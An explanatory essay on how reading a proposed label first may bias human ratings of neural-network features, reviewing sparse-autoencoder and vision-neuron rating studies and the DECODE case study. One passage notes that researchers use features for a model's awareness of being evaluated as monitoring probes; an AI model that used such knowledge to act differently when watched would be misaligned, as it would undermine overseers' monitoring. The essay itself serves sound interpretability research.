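# Anchoring and confirmation bias when raters see a proposed label for a network feature

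## What does a rater of network features judge, and where does the proposed label come in?

Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks work by breaking their internal activity into parts that a person can describe. Researchers call such a part a feature and usually give it a short descriptive label, such as "Arabic script" or "typing errors". To check a label, they ask people or language models to rate how well it fits inputs on which the feature is active. In some of these tasks, the rater reads the label before looking at the inputs. Reading the label first may raise the rating, because someone who already has an answer in mind can find support for it in ambiguous material. Anchoring and confirmation bias, both known from psychology, could have this effect.

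### Features and their labels

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations. Each number belongs to one neuron, but a neuron often doesn't stand for any one concept. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They hypothesize that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept. Such a combination is a direction in the space of activations, which is what most researchers now mean by a feature.

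A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that extracts these directions. It approximates each list of activations x as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f (zero or positive) is how strongly that feature is active on the current input. Training minimises the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the f values. The penalty pushes most f values to zero, so only a few features are active on any input, and the dictionary can contain far more directions than there are neurons. Bricken and colleagues extracted between 512 and 131,072 features from a layer of 512 neurons, depending on the run. Kim, Lee and colleagues note in *DECODE* (2026) that SAEs typically have 16,384 to 262,144 features.

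A single neuron can also serve as a feature. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are easier to describe than the field had assumed. They also produce short written descriptions of neurons, so a rater faces the same question of whether the description fits.

Training does not give a feature a name. To work out what a feature is about, researchers collect activating examples, which are short texts or images on which the feature is active, usually with the exact words or regions marked. In two simple cases from Kim and colleagues, a feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" tracks mathematics, and one active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" tracks typing errors. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants saw five images with activation scores on top and had to name the common concept, which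 was tree branches for one neuron and bodies of water for another. The session covered only those two neurons and took 25 minutes on average.

Most features are less clear-cut, and the rater's judgment depends heavily on which examples the researcher picks. Bricken and colleagues studied one feature for Arabic script in detail. Where the feature was strongly active, 98% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) were Arabic script, but where it was barely active, only 25% were. A rater shown only the strongest examples would see an almost perfect pattern and miss most of the exceptions that a rater shown the whole range has to interpret.

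Nobody can read examples for 100,000 features, so a language model usually writes the labels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) showed a model 40 activating examples per feature, each 32 tokens long with delimiters around the active tokens, and asked for a concise description of what the examples had in common. One feature was active on phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and its label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". Such labels are typically 10 or 20 tokens long, according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on the strongest examples were specific but missed weaker activity, while labels based on an even spread of examples could be too broad to mean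 much.

Some labels are wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a feature that picked out Italian items in a test set almost perfectly, with a score of 0.989 where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Its automatically generated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A hurried rater might accept that label if the examples happened to contain Italian surnames.

A label can also describe a feature's inputs passably but leave out what the feature does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron that pushes a model towards the word "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the Gospel writer. The machine-written description of what activates the neuron does not mention the name. A rater who sees only activating examples is unlikely to notice such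 an omission.

### Two different judgments

A rater can judge whether a feature has any clear meaning (an interpretability rating) or how well a particular label describes the feature's activating examples (a fit rating).

Raters can judge a feature's interpretability without seeing a proposed label. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), raters decided whether any explanation covered a feature's behaviour, typed in the explanation if they found one, and rated the feature's interpretability as "Yes", "No" or "Maybe". In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers wrote a description of each feature and scored its interpretability from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen SAE features scored 52.8, and features from two sets of circuits (groups of features that jointly produce a behaviour) scored 62.3 and 81.5.

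For a fit rating, somebody has to supply the label. Paulo and colleagues asked people to place each pairing of label and text on a four-point scale:

1. the label is unrelated to the text;
2. it is vaguely related;
3. it is incomplete, but present in the text;
4. it describes the active tokens.

The two ratings can differ, because a feature may have an obvious pattern that its label misses, or no pattern and a label that still sounds reasonable. Kim and colleagues build their diagnostic system around this distinction. If the examples share nothing, the problem is in the SAE, and the user files the feature under "Noisy Activation". If the examples share something that the label leaves out, the problem is in the model that wrote the label, and the category is "Missed Syntax" or "Missed Context". The judging prompt in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) likewise has separate scores from 1 to 5 for how consistent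 the examples are and for whether the label gives a single specific account of them. A vague umbrella label gets a 2 on the second scale, however many examples it covers.

The rubric of Bricken and colleagues mixes the two judgments. The rater forms an interpretation, then scores confidence in it (0 to 3), the consistency of the most active tokens with it (0 to 5) and several other criteria, for a maximum of 14. The median neuron scored 0 and the median slice of a feature's activity scored 12. The consistency item is in effect a fit rating of the rater's own label, so only the rater's own wording can sway it. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), in which two authors did the rating, warns that raters may be overconfident in their reading of a feature that mixes several meanings.

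### An invented case: "legal disputes"

Suppose eight snippets activate a feature and a language model has proposed the label "legal disputes". Anna follows a label-first procedure, reading the label and then the snippets. Ben follows a label-after procedure, in which he reads the snippets and writes his own description before seeing the label. Both then rate the label on the four-point scale.

| Snippet (active word in bold) | Anna, label-first | Ben, label-after |
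|---|---|---|
| The tenants **sued** their landlord over the deposit | 4 | 4 |
| A judge threw out the patent **claim** | 4 | 4 |
| The two firms **settled** the day before the trial | 4 | 4 |
| Her lawyers will **appeal** the ruling | 4 | 4 |
| He **contested** his father's will in court | 4 | 4 |
| The neighbours have **fought** over that hedge for years | 4 | 2 |
| The union **rejected** the company's final pay offer | 4 | 2 |
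| Critics **disagreed** sharply about the film's ending | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 3.6 | 3.1 |

The first five snippets plainly fit, and the last does not. Anna and Ben differ only because of the snippets about the hedge and the pay offer. Anna has "legal disputes" in mind when she reads about the hedge, so she pictures a lawsuit over a property boundary, which the snippet doesn't rule out. The pay offer makes her think of labour law and arbitration. Ben reads the snippets before seeing the label and writes "people on opposite sides of a disagreement". When he then sees the label, he notices that neither snippet mentions a court and marks the label as only vaguely related.

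Anna and Ben also disagree about why the film critics don't fit the label. Anna thinks the label is good and the feature is slightly noisy, so she would keep the label. Ben's description covers all eight snippets, so he thinks the feature is clean and the label is too narrow, and he would rewrite the label.

Inflation is the part of a fit rating that comes from seeing the label first rather than from how well the label matches the feature. If Anna's generous readings are unwarranted, her average is inflated by half a point. But the hedge snippet could come from a report on a court case that the 32-token window cut off, in which case the label helped her see something real that Ben missed. The gap between two such raters is therefore only a starting point for measuring inflation.

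Anchoring happens when a value or answer seen earlier pulls a later judgement toward it. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) uses the word more narrowly, for a refusal to change one's initial judgement despite contrary evidence. The wider sense applies here because the rater sees someone else's proposed label before judging anything. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice or weigh evidence in a way that favours a hypothesis already in mind. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) also includes the tendency to recall more of what agrees with one's views.

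Suppose Anna has to give one overall score. Under anchoring alone, she could read every snippet exactly as Ben does, with five good matches, two doubtful ones and a miss, and still answer "4" because she started by assuming the label was correct and adjusted too little. Confirmation bias changes how she reads the snippets. She looks for a court in the hedge snippet, decides there could be one, and passes quickly over the film critics. If the interface let her request more examples, she might search for "lawsuit" and never for "quarrel". Both biases produce the same high score, so we can't tell them apart from the score alone.

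### What depends on the ratings

Half a point on a four-point scale can matter when researchers use the ratings to compare methods of writing labels. If one method tends to produce broad labels and another narrow ones, raters who see the label first would probably favour the first method even if the second were more accurate, because broad labels leave more room for generous reading. *SAEExplainer* (2026) guards against this by giving raters a task with a right answer. Three annotators each read labels for 50 features and chose which of two similar texts activated the feature. The methods were then compared by the number of correct choices, which generous reading does not increase much.

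Researchers also use human ratings to validate automated scores, which they need because people cannot rate thousands of features. Paulo and colleagues compared several such scores with human fit ratings of 81 labels on 700 texts. The best was "fuzzing", in which a language model reads the label and decides whether the marked tokens in a text are the active ones. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69, compared with 0.59 for "detection", in which the model decides whether a whole text activates the feature. Kim and colleagues later applied both scores, and a third from the same source, to 16,384 features. If raters had added the same half point to every label, these correlations would not change, because the ranking would stay the same. But the correlations could be distorted if raters added more to some labels than to others, which the argument about broad labels suggests they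 might.

Pass marks are more easily distorted, because even a uniform shift in ratings can move borderline labels from fail to pass. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of machine-written interpretations of 40 features and counted 4 or more as a pass. One researcher's decisions matched those based on the system's own score for 38 features, the other's matched for 37, and the two researchers agreed with each other on 92.5%. This agreement is good, but it can't rule out inflated ratings, because reading the same interpretation may bias both people in the same direction.

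The most serious use of labels is deciding which features to rely on. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe how its researchers find features that are active in worrying transcripts, such as features for distress or for a model's awareness that it is being evaluated, and use them as probes to monitor other transcripts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons for detecting harmful text and steering a model's behaviour partly by their automated descriptions. Other researchers draw conclusions about the world directly from labels. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* cites work in which a feature labelled "mentions being surprised or shocked" predicted higher engagement with news. If that feature actually tracked exclamation marks, the claim about what readers like would be wrong. Similarly, a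 probe built on a badly labelled feature would detect the wrong thing.

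## When do existing rating studies show the label?

In some studies of network features, human raters see a finished label next to the activating examples and judge how well it fits. In others, raters see the examples without a label and write a description themselves. Studies of neurons in image networks mostly use the first design, and studies of SAE features in language models mostly use the second.

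The vision studies that show raters a label are *Network Dissection* (2017), *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) and *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024). Each introduced a method for labelling neurons automatically and asked crowdworkers to check the labels. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), crowdworkers wrote the descriptions. Among the language-model studies, *From Input to Output* gave raters model-written interpretations. Raters wrote their own interpretations in the studies by Bricken and colleagues, in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, and in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which covered another type of SAE.

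| Study | Raters | What they rated | Proposed label on screen? | Question and scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Network Dissection* | Crowdworkers | Units in five layers of one network, 15 images each | Yes | Does the phrase describe most of the highlighted patches? Yes or no |
| *CLIP-Dissect* | 3 crowdworkers per neuron | Up to 200 neurons in each of five layers of two networks, 10 images each | Yes | Does the description match the images? Five points |
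| *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* | Crowdworkers | Vision neurons, 10 images each | Yes, four at once | "Does description accurately describe most of the above 10 images?" 1 to 5 for each, then a choice of the best |
| *From Input to Output* | 2 researchers | 40 features | Yes | Fit to inputs, fit to outputs, plausibility of the link between them; 1 to 5 for each |
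| *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* | 3 crowdworkers per neuron | Neurons in seven networks | No | One-sentence summary of the highlighted regions, no rating |
| Bricken and colleagues | 1 author of the paper | 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons | None mentioned | Own interpretation, then up to 14 points |
| *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* | 5 for one model, 7 for another | 150 and 192 features | None mentioned | Own explanation, then: is the feature interpretable? Yes, maybe or no |
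| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | 5 | One feature per rater from each of 81 SAEs, 405 ratings in all | None mentioned | Is the feature mostly monosemantic (does it have one meaning)? Yes, maybe or no, with a short explanation |
| *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* | 2 authors of the paper | 30 features from each of 14 SAEs | None mentioned | Is there a clear explanation for the feature's behaviour? Share of features that pass |
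| *Sparse Feature Circuits* | Machine learning researchers | Random features and neurons, and the 30 most influential of each for two tasks | None mentioned | Own description, then interpretability and semantic complexity, 0 to 100 for each |

Other recent studies also differ in whether they show raters a label. Paulo and colleagues (2025) gave raters a label with each text, whereas participants in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) had to name the common concept themselves.

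### Label and examples on the same screen

In *Network Dissection*, raters saw a word or short phrase with fifteen images. Highlighting marked the patches that most activated one unit of the network (roughly a neuron). The researchers put two sets of labels to the same vote, one produced by their automated method and one written by people. According to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the work, the researchers kept the most common human description of each unit, or the most confident one where people disagreed. Raters then read these descriptions and voted on whether they were valid. Only units whose descriptions passed counted as interpretable, and a second group of raters voted on the human labels for those units. The table gives the percentage of labels raters accepted in each layer, from the layer nearest the image to the deepest.

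| Source of label | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Automated method | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

Raters clearly do reject labels that they have in front of them. This limits how large the bias can have been. Let p be the share of labels that really fit, r the rate at which raters accept those, and a the rate at which they accept the rest. The overall acceptance rate is then

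y = p·r + (1 − p)·a

If raters accept fitting labels at least as often as ill-fitting ones, their acceptance rate for ill-fitting labels cannot exceed their overall acceptance rate. Under that assumption, raters accepted at most 37% of the ill-fitting automated labels in the first layer and at most 71% in the fifth, though the fifth-layer limit rules out very little. A wrong-label control would measure the acceptance rate for ill-fitting labels directly.

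The results for the human-written labels are harder to interpret. Between 9% and 24% of these labels failed the second vote after passing the first, so seeing a label doesn't make every rater accept it. But the first vote used ratings of how well a description fit a unit to decide whether the unit was interpretable. If reading a description made the first group too generous, some units without a clear meaning would have been counted as interpretable.

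The wording of the question also matters. If raters are asked whether a label fits "most" of fifteen patches, they can say yes when it fits only eight. If a label plainly fits seven and an eighth is ambiguous, the rater's answer depends on how generously they read the eighth. On a graded scale, the same generous reading would probably change the rating less.

*CLIP-Dissect* used a graded scale and three raters per neuron. The raters were in the United States and had at least 10,000 approved tasks and approval ratings above 98%. On average they agreed with the descriptions, and agreed most in the very early and very late layers. Careful raters and repeated ratings reduce random error, but not a bias that all three raters share. The descriptions came from a list of 20,000 common English words, so raters had to decide how broadly to interpret a single word.

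In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, raters saw four competing descriptions of each neuron, rated each from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", and then chose the best match. The final choice is probably the safer measure, because a rater who is generous to all four descriptions still has to prefer one. However, it doesn't show whether the chosen description is a good match, and raters may still choose a broad description over an accurate narrow one. The instructions also encouraged raters to look up unfamiliar descriptions in a dictionary or on Google Image search. This helps raters understand the descriptions, but a rater who searches for images sees typical pictures of the label before deciding whether the neuron's pictures match, and so has an even firmer idea of what to look for.

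None of these three interfaces enforces an order. The question about "the above 10 images" suggests that the images came first on the page, so a rater could look through them before reading any description. But raters did not have to record an impression before reading on, so the procedure falls somewhere between label-first and label-after. Any inflation is probably smaller than if every rater had read the label first, but we cannot determine how much smaller from the published ratings. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) criticise the same three studies for showing raters only the most strongly activating inputs. In *DECODE*, the subject of the next section, raters read the explanation first.

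*From Input to Output* presents a language-model agent that writes three texts about each SAE feature, so the raters read more than a short phrase. The first text describes what activates the feature, the second describes what the model becomes more likely to write when the feature is amplified, and the third explains the connection. For instance, a feature might respond to words about cats and promote words such as "cute" and "lovely". Two researchers with SAE experience rated all three texts for 40 features. Their rating of the first text is a fit rating in the sense used here, although the main comparison with the system's own score used their ratings of the third.

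The agent had already revised these texts for up to ten rounds, stopping early if they passed all the automated checks. In the full set of 250 features, revision raised the share that passed every check from 8% to 80%. In one of the checks, a language model judged whether the evidence supported the connection, so most of the explanations the human raters read had already passed a similar judgment. The revisions may well have made the texts more accurate, but they may also have made them more convincing than a first draft, which would give raters more reason to accept them when the evidence is ambiguous.

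The study's two researchers agreed more when they judged a proposed answer than when they classified features without seeing one. When they judged whether the proposed connection was plausible, kappa was 0.826 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). They also sorted each feature into one of three categories, according to whether its inputs and outputs had the same meaning, related meanings or no coherent relation, without seeing the system's own classification. Kappa for this task was 0.576, and they chose the same category for 70% of features. A shared anchor would produce this difference, but the categories may simply be harder to apply than a judgment of plausibility, and with 40 features the comparison is only suggestive.

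### The rater writes the description

Five SAE studies had raters write their own descriptions, and none mentions showing them a machine-written label. Two of the studies produced such labels in separate automated experiments. Bricken and colleagues had the language model Claude write explanations, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues had Gemini Flash do so for 1,000 features of each SAE. Rajamanoharan and colleagues don't list what was in the "summary information" that accompanied their examples, so it is slightly less certain than in the other studies that their raters saw no label.

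A screen without a label can still contain strong hints. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the rater first saw the tokens on which the feature was most active, then the tokens whose probability changed most when the researchers switched the feature off, and finally the example contexts, shaded by activation. For the invented "legal disputes" feature, the first list might read "sued, claim, settled, appeal", and a rater would think of the law before reading the examples. The list works much like a short label, although it comes straight from the feature's activity rather than from somebody's interpretation of it. Raters in the study by Bricken and colleagues and in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* also saw which tokens a feature promotes.

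The raters in *Sparse Feature Circuits* were not typical crowdworkers either. The researchers recruited them from an online community of machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and acknowledge that this influenced the results. Random neurons averaged 32.6 on the 100-point interpretability scale, compared with 52.8 for random SAE features. Neurons that mattered for one of the two tasks averaged 30.2, and those for the other 36.0.

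The researchers also noticed that raters tended to describe features by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns, such as "plural nouns". This is one reason to show a label, since a rater who reads "plural nouns" will check the grammar and may correctly accept a label they would never have thought of. When ratings rise after people see a label, some of the increase could therefore come from correcting this mistake.

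Raters in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* saw the twenty strongest examples of each feature and a random sample of weaker ones. They counted a feature as interpretable only if they found a clear pattern in all twenty and throughout the weaker sample. Between 60% and 97% of the features they rated in each SAE qualified. They expected to make mistakes in both directions, since they might also miss abstract patterns that were hard to spot in the display. With only 30 features rated per SAE, the 95% confidence interval for the lowest figure runs from 41% to 77%, so a bias of ten percentage points would be hard to detect in a single SAE.

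### What "blinded" covers

Several of these papers call their raters blinded, usually meaning that the raters did not know where a feature came from, rather than that they did not see a label. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, raters saw the features in random order and did not know which type of SAE, which layer or which part of the network each one came from, so that the comparison between gated and standard SAEs would not favour either. (Because of a debugging problem, raters of one model did know when features came from its attention layers.) Rajamanoharan and colleagues closely followed this set-up and also call their study blinded. Bricken and colleagues describe their annotator as blinded without saying to what, but he presumably did not know whether he was scoring a feature or a neuron, since the study compared the two. *Interpreting Attention Layer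 Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* does not mention blinding.

In *From Input to Output*, the two researchers did not see the system's scores or each other's ratings, so they could not copy them. But both had to read the interpretation in order to rate it, and it could still have swayed them. A study of this kind has to show raters the label eventually. It could only withhold the label until the rater had recorded a description, or leave the rater unsure whether the label belonged to the feature.

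Hiding the type of SAE from raters is the right precaution for comparing SAEs. The gated study compared pairs of features from the same part of the same model, with both features in a pair rated by the same person. A lenient rater would be lenient to both, so most of the leniency would cancel out. With "no" counted as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The researchers concluded that the two types were at least comparable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues likewise found similar ratings for the three types they compared.

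Rater bias can distort absolute figures even when it barely affects comparisons. If raters are too ready to see a pattern, the percentage of "interpretable" features may be too high for both SAEs in a comparison while the difference between them stays almost the same. Average fit ratings may be too high in the same way when raters see a label.

### The self-made anchor

A rater who sees no label soon forms a hypothesis anyway, and in the procedure of Bricken and colleagues this was an explicit step. They divided each feature's activity, from zero to its maximum, into eleven equal intervals. One of the authors, Adam Jermyn, formed an interpretation after looking at examples from the whole range and at the tokens that the feature promotes. He then scored individual intervals against that interpretation, on average two or three per feature or neuron. The researchers wanted to avoid a weakness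 of earlier work, which had concentrated on the strongest examples.

The rubric awards points as follows:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Consistency of the strongly active tokens with it | 0–5 |
| Consistency of the promoted tokens with it | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, whether their effects are clearly separate in size from those that do | 0–1 |
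| Specificity of the interpretation | 0–3 |

A feature can score at most 14, because it can earn the single point in the fourth row only if it loses a point in the third. Up to eight points depend on how well the evidence agrees with an interpretation the annotator has already formed. The other six depend on the annotator's judgment of the interpretation itself.

An annotator's own interpretation, once settled, can act as an anchor in the same way as a proposed label. In the invented case of the "legal disputes" feature, Ben wrote "people on opposite sides of a disagreement" and so had no reason to see a lawsuit in the quarrel over the hedge. If the first few snippets had led him to write "lawsuits", he would have expected a lawsuit there, as Anna did. He might have held on to that idea more firmly than she did because it was his own, or he might have broadened his description to include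 the hedge. The rubric discourages broadening by rewarding specificity, but only up to a point, because a broader interpretation can gain up to five points for consistency and lose at most three for vagueness.

Even with an unbiased annotator, some agreement was guaranteed, because he chose the interpretation to fit examples from the full range of activity and then scored intervals from that same range. Bricken and colleagues avoided this problem in their automated experiment. Claude wrote each explanation from 49 examples and then, in a new conversation, used it to predict the feature's activity on 60 different ones. The human procedure had no equivalent step.

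Even so, the results suggest that the annotator's ratings reflected the evidence and not only his own interpretations. He found the stronger intervals more consistent with his interpretations than the weaker ones, whereas a rater who saw his hypothesis everywhere would have scored them all alike. He also gave up when he could not form a hypothesis, which happened with the typical neuron and is why the median neuron scored 0. The researchers regarded a score above 8 as quite interpretable, and the median feature interval scored well above that.

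They also examined features from a network whose weights they had randomly shuffled. In the manual analysis, some of these features scored 0, and the rest scored lower than features from the real network. Part of that gap arises because the tokens promoted by a shuffled network's features make no sense and so earn no points. The automated method did worse on this check, giving the shuffled network's features a higher median score than the real network's.

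A self-made anchor is probably less harmful than a proposed one, for two reasons. An annotator who sees no pattern can write nothing, but a rater who has just read a label always has a hypothesis to try out. A self-made hypothesis must also have come from something in the examples, while a proposed label may be wrong from the start. Label-free ratings are still not an unbiased baseline, because raters can anchor on their own hypotheses. An experiment that compares them with label-first ratings will measure the extra effect of somebody else's hypothesis, and could underestimate the effect of having any hypothesis in mind.

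Researchers can check for a self-made anchor by having several people describe the same feature independently. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* did this with three annotators per neuron. The annotators were told that the highlighted regions might show several different things, so they did not have to force a single theme onto the images. If all three describe the same pattern, it is unlikely to be one person's first guess. Studies of SAE features rarely allow this check. Bricken and colleagues relied on a single annotator, and in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* only one person rated each feature.

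## What happened when feature raters read the explanation first?

The DECODE case study by Kim and colleagues is the closest thing to a direct test of reading order on network features. Three interpretability researchers used the system to check machine-written labels. One read the proposed labels before the activating examples, and the other two looked at the examples first. The researcher who read the labels first made three mistakes that came to light later, each time rejecting a label that fitted, which is the opposite of inflation.

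### The screen and the task

The features came from a 16,384-feature SAE trained on one layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight language model. Each feature had 20 activating examples, five from each of four bands of activation strength, so the experts saw both weak and strong activations. Three language models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each supplied a label.

DECODE cuts these labels into phrases and groups phrases of similar meaning into "consensus clusters". On screen, the most central phrase stands for the whole cluster, and darker shading means more agreement between the models. The shading follows this score:

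cluster score = (number of models in the cluster − 1) / 2 × (sum of the phrase weights)

Each model has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases. If each of the three models wrote one phrase, a cluster containing all three phrases would score 3, and a cluster containing two would score 1. A cluster from one model always scores 0. An expert who reads a dark cluster therefore learns that several models agree on it, which probably makes it more persuasive than a single label.

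The experts worked through three stages:

1. They compared pairs of similar features and removed pairs that divided one concept arbitrarily. In one such pair, a feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but another feature covered "state".
2. They decided whether the labels of each remaining feature fitted its examples, and marked the feature "Well-Explained" or "Need Revision".
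3. They looked for the cause of each failure among the "Need Revision" features. They could also change the verdict to "Well-Explained".

In Stage 1, Kim and colleagues deliberately put the best-scoring label above the examples, as an "initial interpretive anchor". In Stage 2, the examples are at the top, followed by the clusters and then the full labels with their automated scores. This order is meant to let experts find the pattern for themselves, so that they notice things the language models missed, but they can still look at the clusters first.

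Each expert had a 30-minute tutorial and then about two hours for the three stages. That was too little time to judge all 16,384 features, so each expert judged between 138 and 168 items (pairs in Stage 1, single features in the later stages), and a classifier trained on those decisions predicted the rest.

### "Missing" and "citation omitted"

One expert, P2, read the clusters before the examples. For feature 10361, the cluster was "missing". P2 searched the examples for that pattern, found few matches and marked the feature "Need Revision". In Stage 3, P2 looked at the feature again more closely and saw that the examples expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted". P2 then changed the verdict to "Well-Explained", and did the same for features 15101 and 5026.

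P1 and P3 consistently formed a hypothesis from the examples before they looked at the clusters. Kim and colleagues report that neither showed the anchoring effect.

P1 did use a cluster as a starting point once, after finding no concept in the examples of feature 582. The cluster suggested "careful examination of records". P1 went back to the examples with this idea, found several that didn't match and marked the feature "Need Revision". P1 rejected the label even though one would expect a proposed label to influence raters most when a feature is ambiguous. P1 may have been more sceptical after already looking for a pattern and finding none, but one feature isn't enough to tell.

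P2 seems to have used the label as a search term. Someone searching for "missing" will notice "missing" and "missed" but can easily overlook "omitted", and finding fewer matches makes the label look worse. In the invented "legal disputes" example, if the proposed label had been "lawsuits", Anna might have looked for lawsuits, found the snippet about tenants who sued their landlord, and given a lower rating to the one about lawyers planning to appeal a ruling. She might then have been too strict, whereas she was too generous with the broader label.

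If that is right, the direction of the error depends on the wording of the label, which can vary even for a single feature. On Neuronpedia, a website with a public page for each feature, a similar feature of the same SAE (feature 8412) has two machine-written labels. One is "terms related to absence or oversight". The other begins with "the word 'missing'" and then adds related concepts such as loss and omission. A rater who read only the first label would probably accept "citation omitted" at once, while a rater who took the opening words of the second literally might not. The labels are above the activations, so anyone who reads down the page reads the labels first.

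Raters who read the examples first can also miss patterns. P3, who worked that way, found surface patterns easier to overlook than patterns of meaning, much as raters in *Sparse Feature Circuits* overlooked grammatical patterns.

### Errors that the procedure could not reveal

In all three known errors, the rater was too harsh, but the procedure could hardly have revealed cases where the rater was too generous. Only features marked "Need Revision" in Stage 2 went on to Stage 3, where the expert might inspect them again. If P2 read a cluster, saw it everywhere in an ambiguous set of examples and accepted it, P2 would have had no reason to reconsider. The three reversals therefore show that reading the label first can make a rater too strict, but not that it does so more often than it makes a rater too lenient.

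One detail hints that P2's acceptances were hard to change. P2 was the only expert who used the automated scores to check "Well-Explained" verdicts. When a score was worse than chance, P2 went back to the examples, found no new pattern and kept the verdict. Perhaps P2 was right and the scores were wrong, since P1 and P3 gave the scores little weight. But a rater who had settled on the proposed label too early would have done the same.

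### Did reading order cause the reversals?

The experts chose their own reading order, so whatever led P2 to read the clusters first could also have affected P2's judgments. P2 had also worked in the field longer than the others. The experts differed mainly in how strictly they chose between "Well-Explained" and "Noisy Activation", the category for features whose examples share no pattern. With only three experts, a personal difference in strictness can't be distinguished from an effect of reading order.

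Kim and colleagues report how many features each expert personally judged "Well-Explained" in Stages 2 and 3 combined. Subtracting the features that the expert put in other categories in Stage 3 gives the count for each stage.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at first | Examples | Clusters | Examples |
| Experience | 1.5 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| Features judged in Stage 2 | 45 | 36 | 48 |
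| Of these, "Well-Explained" | 28 (62%) | 17 (47%) | 31 (65%) |
| Average time per feature in Stage 2 | 56 seconds | 45 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Features judged in Stage 3 | 34 | 52 | 61 |
| Of these, "Well-Explained" | 13 (38%) | 23 (44%) | 30 (49%) |
| Macro-F1 of the expert's own labels | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

P2 accepted a smaller share of features in Stage 2 than the other experts did, as one would expect if searching for literal wording made P2 too strict. But with so few features, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance, and the experts mostly judged different features.

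The Stage 3 figures weaken the contrast between P2 and the others. P1 and P3 also decided in Stage 3 that many features were well explained after all. The classifier or an automatic cut-off may have sent most of these features there, but Kim and colleagues don't say how many the expert had rejected earlier. Each expert inspected only 34 to 61 of the roughly 8,000 to 9,000 features that reached Stage 3 in each session, so P1 and P3 may also have had few chances to reverse their Stage 2 rejections.

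The change of screen is another possible reason for P2's reversals. In Stage 2, the cluster shows only its central phrase, and the expert has to look further down or hover to find the others. In Stage 3, the cluster expands to list every phrase. If the list for feature 10361 included words such as "absence" or "omission", P2 could have recognised "citation omitted" simply because the label was now more complete. Stage 3 also shows the examples twice, once marked for surface patterns and once for patterns of meaning, which makes paraphrases easier to spot. P2 may therefore have been misled by a one-word summary rather than by the order of reading. If so, P1 and P3 were less likely to be misled because they already had a pattern in mind when they reached the summary.

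### What the accuracy scores can tell us

The last row of the table compares each expert's own labels with a reference set of 233 features. The F1 score for each category combines the share of features the expert put in that category that belong there with the share of the category's features that the expert found. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over the five categories, and a perfect score is 1. P2 scored 0.65, slightly better than the experts who looked at the examples first.

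This doesn't show that reading the label first is harmless, because the score uses final labels, and P2 had corrected the three known errors by then. The score also detects changes in fit judgments poorly. Two rare categories, for labels that miss a surface pattern or a context, contain only 27 of the 233 features but make up two fifths of the average. A few lucky decisions in those categories could offset several mistakes about whether a label fits.

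The reference labels may also be biased. One of the DECODE researchers and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, labelled the features independently, and the researcher then read the model's rationale before settling the final labels. He had not seen the experts' labels, but he used the same interface, where the proposed labels and clusters were available. If seeing a label makes people too generous, his labels could be too generous as well, and an expert who made the same mistake would be marked correct. Kim and colleagues describe the set as one author's interpretation of the categories, not as independent ground truth.

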